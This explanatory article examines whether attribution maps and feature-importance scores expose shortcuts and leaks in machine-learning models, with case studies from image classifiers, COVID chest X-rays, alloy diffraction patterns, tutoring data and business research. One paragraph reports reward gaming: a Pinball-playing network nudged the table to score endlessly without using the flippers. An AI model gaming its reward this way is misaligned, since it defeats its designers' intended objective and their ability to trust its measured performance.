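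The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from car to horse. Both models were given the same tag, yet the same method produced different maps for them. The maps therefore can't mark the tag only because it stands out, a possibility raised by the watermark experiment in the previous section.

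The Fisher vector classifier seems less likely to fail on horses in the real world than Lapuschkin and colleagues expect, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and it still did well on the benchmark. Suppose 5 percent of all pictures show a horse, and the tag appears on a fifth of those and nowhere else. A tag then makes a horse certain, but its absence only lowers the probability from 5 to about 4 percent, so the classifier needs other features to recognize most horses.

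The share of pictures that carry the tag also affects the chance of noticing the problem. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a single test image can be enough to expose a classifier like this one. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, someone who inspects ten at random has an 89 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For a cue on 1 percent of pictures, the chance is about 10 percent.

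### Sorting thousands of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to avoid relying on luck. It calculates an attribution map for every image in a class and groups similar maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the other two highlighted the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

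SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue because the photographs showed sky, and the network had learned to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the padding was made strongly affected the network's output, which confirms that the network relied on it. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

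A third example is a network that played the Atari game Pinball. As training went on, its LRP maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers watched the games in which this happened and found that the network never used the flippers. Instead, it nudged the simulated table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch, scoring indefinitely. A real machine would probably have registered a tilt and ended the turn.

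The recordings confirm what the network did, but they are weaker evidence of which inputs it relied on. A network can respond to the flippers' position on the screen without using the flippers. Hiding the flippers and checking whether play changed would have tested the attribution map directly.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks relied on confounded features instead of signs of disease and failed when tested in new hospitals. They write that the way researchers had gathered the training data created a nearly ideal setting for learning shortcuts.

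If every positive X-ray comes from one hospital and every negative one from another, any trace of the hospital, such as the style of its lettering or the brightness of its scans, predicts the label perfectly. These traces may also be much easier for a network to detect than a faint shadow in the lungs.

According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, DeGrave and colleagues examined the networks' inputs using attribution and generative adversarial networks. Generative adversarial networks learn to produce realistic images, so they can show what would make a negative X-ray look positive. The drop in accuracy at new hospitals is the strongest evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't by itself identify the feature responsible.

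DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a network uses medically relevant features, because the same shortcut can work in many hospitals. For instance, if many hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable scanners will do well in all of them. Attribution might point to such a shortcut when testing on outside data cannot reveal it.

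Attributions can also look reassuring when the data are biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux combined a network that outlines the lungs with one that classifies the X-ray. LRP marked areas that radiologists also consider important for COVID-19, yet the experiments still revealed a bias in the database. A map shows which areas influenced the network's output, but a mark on the lungs could reflect a shadow caused by the disease or the contrast of one hospital's scanner.

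### Diffraction patterns and pixel noise

A network can use the wrong signal even when the right one fills much of the image. In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a study of two networks that estimate the composition of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, from X-ray diffraction patterns. The alloy contains two crystal structures, the alpha and beta phases. Each scatters X-rays into bright spots or rings called Bragg reflections, which physicists use to work out the proportion of each phase.

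Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. One then trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers finished training both on the same kind of data, just 250 experimental patterns, and they reached similar accuracy in conventional tests.

Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network without simulated training had learned to use background texture and pixel noise, whereas the other concentrated on the Bragg reflections. Noise can predict composition if, for example, the exposure or detector settings changed along with the samples. The robustness tests are stronger evidence than the maps because they check how the networks behave when the patterns change.

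The comparison also fits the earlier finding that pretraining affects a feature's availability. Pretraining on photographs teaches a network to recognise textures, which may have made the background easy to use. A simulator links the composition to the reflections through the physics of diffraction, so training on its patterns encourages a network to use the reflections. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already used such a simulator for the same alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

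Low prediction error had looked like good evidence of reliability in this field. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V Using Computer Vision* describes networks trained on 3,008 experimental patterns. On 1,100 patterns from another experiment, one network's estimates of the beta fraction were on average within 0.016 of the values from conventional methods, and the paper calls this level of reliability remarkable. Nothing suggests that this network used noise, and testing on a second experiment is a better check than testing on more of the same data. But background cues could have carried over if both experiments used the same equipment.

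### Answers that leaked into a table

Tables allow a more thorough check, because researchers can remove a whole column and retrain the model. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, predicted whether students on ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, would answer the next question correctly. The model they explained used boosted decision trees, not a neural network, but the problems they found in the data would affect both. The model's thirteen features included the problem's difficulty, the time since the student last practised the skill and the student's accuracy over the last ten answers.

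The version of the 2009 data that they first used stores an answer once for every skill a problem involves, so an answer to a problem on fractions and percentages takes up two rows with the same label. When the software calculates recent accuracy for the second row, it counts the first row as an earlier answer, so the feature includes the label the model is supposed to predict. Of 459,208 rows with a skill, 176,103 were repeats. On the repeats, recent accuracy alone separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.674 on first copies.

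SHAP ranked recent accuracy first of the thirteen features, with an average absolute score of 1.384. After Padi and colleagues removed the repeats, the score fell to 0.213 and the feature dropped to fifth. The first score probably described the first model faithfully, since the leaked answers did help it, but it was not a guide to how students learn.

An earlier version of the paper had mistakenly grouped recent accuracy with features about the timing of practice, and reported that timing dominated the 2009 data but not a larger dataset from 2012. Padi and colleagues withdrew this finding and any advice about spaced review based on it. After the correction, problem difficulty ranked first in both datasets.

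#### A difficulty score that gave away the label

A second leak came from how they calculated each skill's difficulty. To avoid using a row's own answer, they first averaged all the other answers on that skill. Suppose 70 of 100 answers on a skill are correct. A row with a correct answer then gets 69/99, or 0.697, and a row with a wrong answer gets 70/99, or 0.707. A decision tree can split at 0.702 and recover every label.

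The leak doesn't help with new students, whose rows get the plain average of 0.700 whatever they answer. Test AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.63, and skill difficulty accounted for about 36 percent of total SHAP importance. Padi and colleagues fixed the leak by dividing the training rows into five groups and calculating each row's average from the other four groups.

#### What retraining confirmed

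After fixing both problems, they ran a remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) on whole columns and measured AUROC on new students. The table gives the results for the 2012 data, where the model with all thirteen features scored 0.777. A lower score after removal indicates a better ranking. Split gain measures how much a feature improved the trees during training.

| Features removed | Ranked by SHAP | Ranked by split gain | Ranked by permutation importance | Chosen at random |
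| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

SHAP's ranking was clearly better than chance, but the two simpler measures did about as well. Padi and colleagues conclude that any reasonable ranking passes this test, which is fair. They also conclude that the top features influence the model's predictions, but ROAR can't show this because the retrained models may use different features from the original. Permutation importance is better evidence because it tests the original model.

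Their SHAP rankings were also very stable. Across different random splits of the students, the average rank correlation was at least 0.99 for both datasets, and the choice of value function hardly changed the order. But a stable ranking can still result from a leak, because if repeated rows leak answers throughout a dataset, the leaked feature can rank first in every split.

### Explanations that fit one group better than another

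In the cases so far, the data affected what the model learned. The data can also affect how well an explanation describes the model, and this can differ between groups of people. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared an advantaged and a disadvantaged group on LIME's fidelity, which is how closely its simple model matches the model it explains.

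They simulated data with a group label A (1 for the advantaged group), two features L and C, and a yes-or-no outcome. They then changed the data in several ways:

- **Covariate shift.** They left out training examples from the disadvantaged group whose value of L was below a threshold. The overlap between that group's training and test ranges fell from 100 to 20 percent.
- **Concept shift.** They made the relation between L and the outcome differ between the groups.
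- **Omitted variables.** They hid C from the model and varied how strongly it affected the outcome.

Each change widened the gap in fidelity, more so for neural networks than for linear models. Experiments on US census data gave the same results for concept shift and omitted variables.

The concept-shift simulation suggests why. The outcome is likely to be "yes" when

0.5C − L + 1.5AL + β(1 − A)L − 0.2

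is at least zero. In the advantaged group, the weight of L is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. In the disadvantaged group it is β − 1. At β = 1.5, which Mhasawade and colleagues call low concept shift, the weight is also 0.5, so both groups actually follow the same rule. At β = −0.5 it is −1.5, so a higher L makes "yes" more likely in one group and less likely in the other.

A neural network can learn both rules even without seeing A, because L tends to be higher in the advantaged group and so helps to identify its members. LIME then fits a straight line to a function that bends between the groups. A linear model can't learn that bend, so LIME's line can fit it more closely. The more accurate model may therefore have less equal explanations across the groups.

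Mhasawade and colleagues point out that earlier attempts to close such gaps mostly changed the explanation method. Their results suggest checking the data first, because if the training set lacks part of one group's range, a better version of LIME cannot supply the missing examples. Fidelity measures only how well an explanation agrees with the model, so equal fidelity across groups would not show that the model treats them fairly.

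### Scores that researchers read as facts about the world

The withdrawn advice on spaced review inferred what is true of the people in the data from what a model uses, which is a common step. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how often business researchers do this. Among more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, they found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. Of these 150, 42 percent drew conclusions about the data. One paper used SHAP to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

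These papers typically made claims about whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, which of two features matters more, or which few features matter most. Ragodos and colleagues tested all three kinds of claim on data simulated with a linear rule, so they knew how much the outcome truly changes for each unit of each feature. SHAP and LIME often got even the direction of a feature's effect wrong, although the features were independent, none were missing and the model predicted well. Results got worse as the number of features grew.

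For SHAP, the cause is that it compares each feature's value with the feature's average. In the first section's linear example, x₂ got a score of −2 although its weight was +2, because its value was below average. If the features vary symmetrically around their averages, a feature's score has the opposite sign to its weight for half of all inputs. A feature far from its average can also outrank one with a larger effect.

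Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the feature's value minus its average. For x₂, that gives −2/−1 = 2, the true effect. But the correction is unreliable when the feature's value is close to its average. If x₂ were only 0.01 above its average, the exact score would be 0.02, and an estimation error of 0.05 would change the corrected effect from 2 to 7.

Averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, as did changing some of LIME's settings, but combining SHAP with LIME did not, and no remedy removed the problem. Plotting a feature's scores against its values avoids mistakes about signs, because the slope shows whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. Padi and colleagues made such plots and found that a longer gap since a student last practised a skill went with lower predictions in both datasets. A longer gap since the student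 last answered any question went with lower predictions in one dataset and higher predictions in the other, so even a clear slope may not hold in other data.

A marginal effect is also not necessarily causal. For example, guests in cleaner rooms might be more satisfied because clean hotels employ friendlier staff. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about the data, not to confirm them.

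### Did the attribution find the problem?

In three of these cases, Lapuschkin and colleagues used attribution maps to discover what test scores had not revealed, namely the source tag, the aeroplane padding and the trick in Pinball. The padding is the most convincing of the three because people had missed it when they inspected the maps by hand, and editing the images later confirmed that it mattered.

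The other cases are less favourable to attribution methods. DeGrave and colleagues examined systems whose robustness was already in doubt, and the way the data had been collected gave good reason to expect shortcuts. In Bassi and Attux's study, the maps looked right, and other experiments revealed the bias. Xiong and others had documented the repeated rows in the tutoring data years earlier, and Padi and colleagues credit their own discovery partly to testing each feature by itself and partly to removing features and retraining. The diffraction study combined maps with robustness tests, so its result does not depend on the maps alone.

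These three successes are not enough to estimate a success rate. All three come from one paper, which uses them to showcase LRP, a method that several of the paper's authors helped develop. Researchers have little reason to publish a map that revealed nothing, and nobody can count the shortcuts that a map failed to reveal. The text experiments by Eshuijs and by Bastings don't provide that rate either, because the researchers planted the shortcut words themselves and knew what to look for.

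Attribution is more useful for images than for a table with thirteen features. In a table, every feature has its own column, so an analyst can test each one against the label in seconds. That test was enough to flag the leaked answers without any explanation of the model. A source tag in a photograph has no column, so someone has to notice it before they can test it, and an attribution map narrows down where to look.

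A wrong hypothesis does less harm when it is easy to check. Lapuschkin and colleagues could test theirs by pasting a tag onto a picture of a car, and would have lost only a few minutes if it had been wrong. A hotel manager who reads a SHAP score as a fact about guests, or a teacher who reads one as a fact about students, needs an experiment with real people to find out that this reading is wrong. They may change the service or the lessons without running one.
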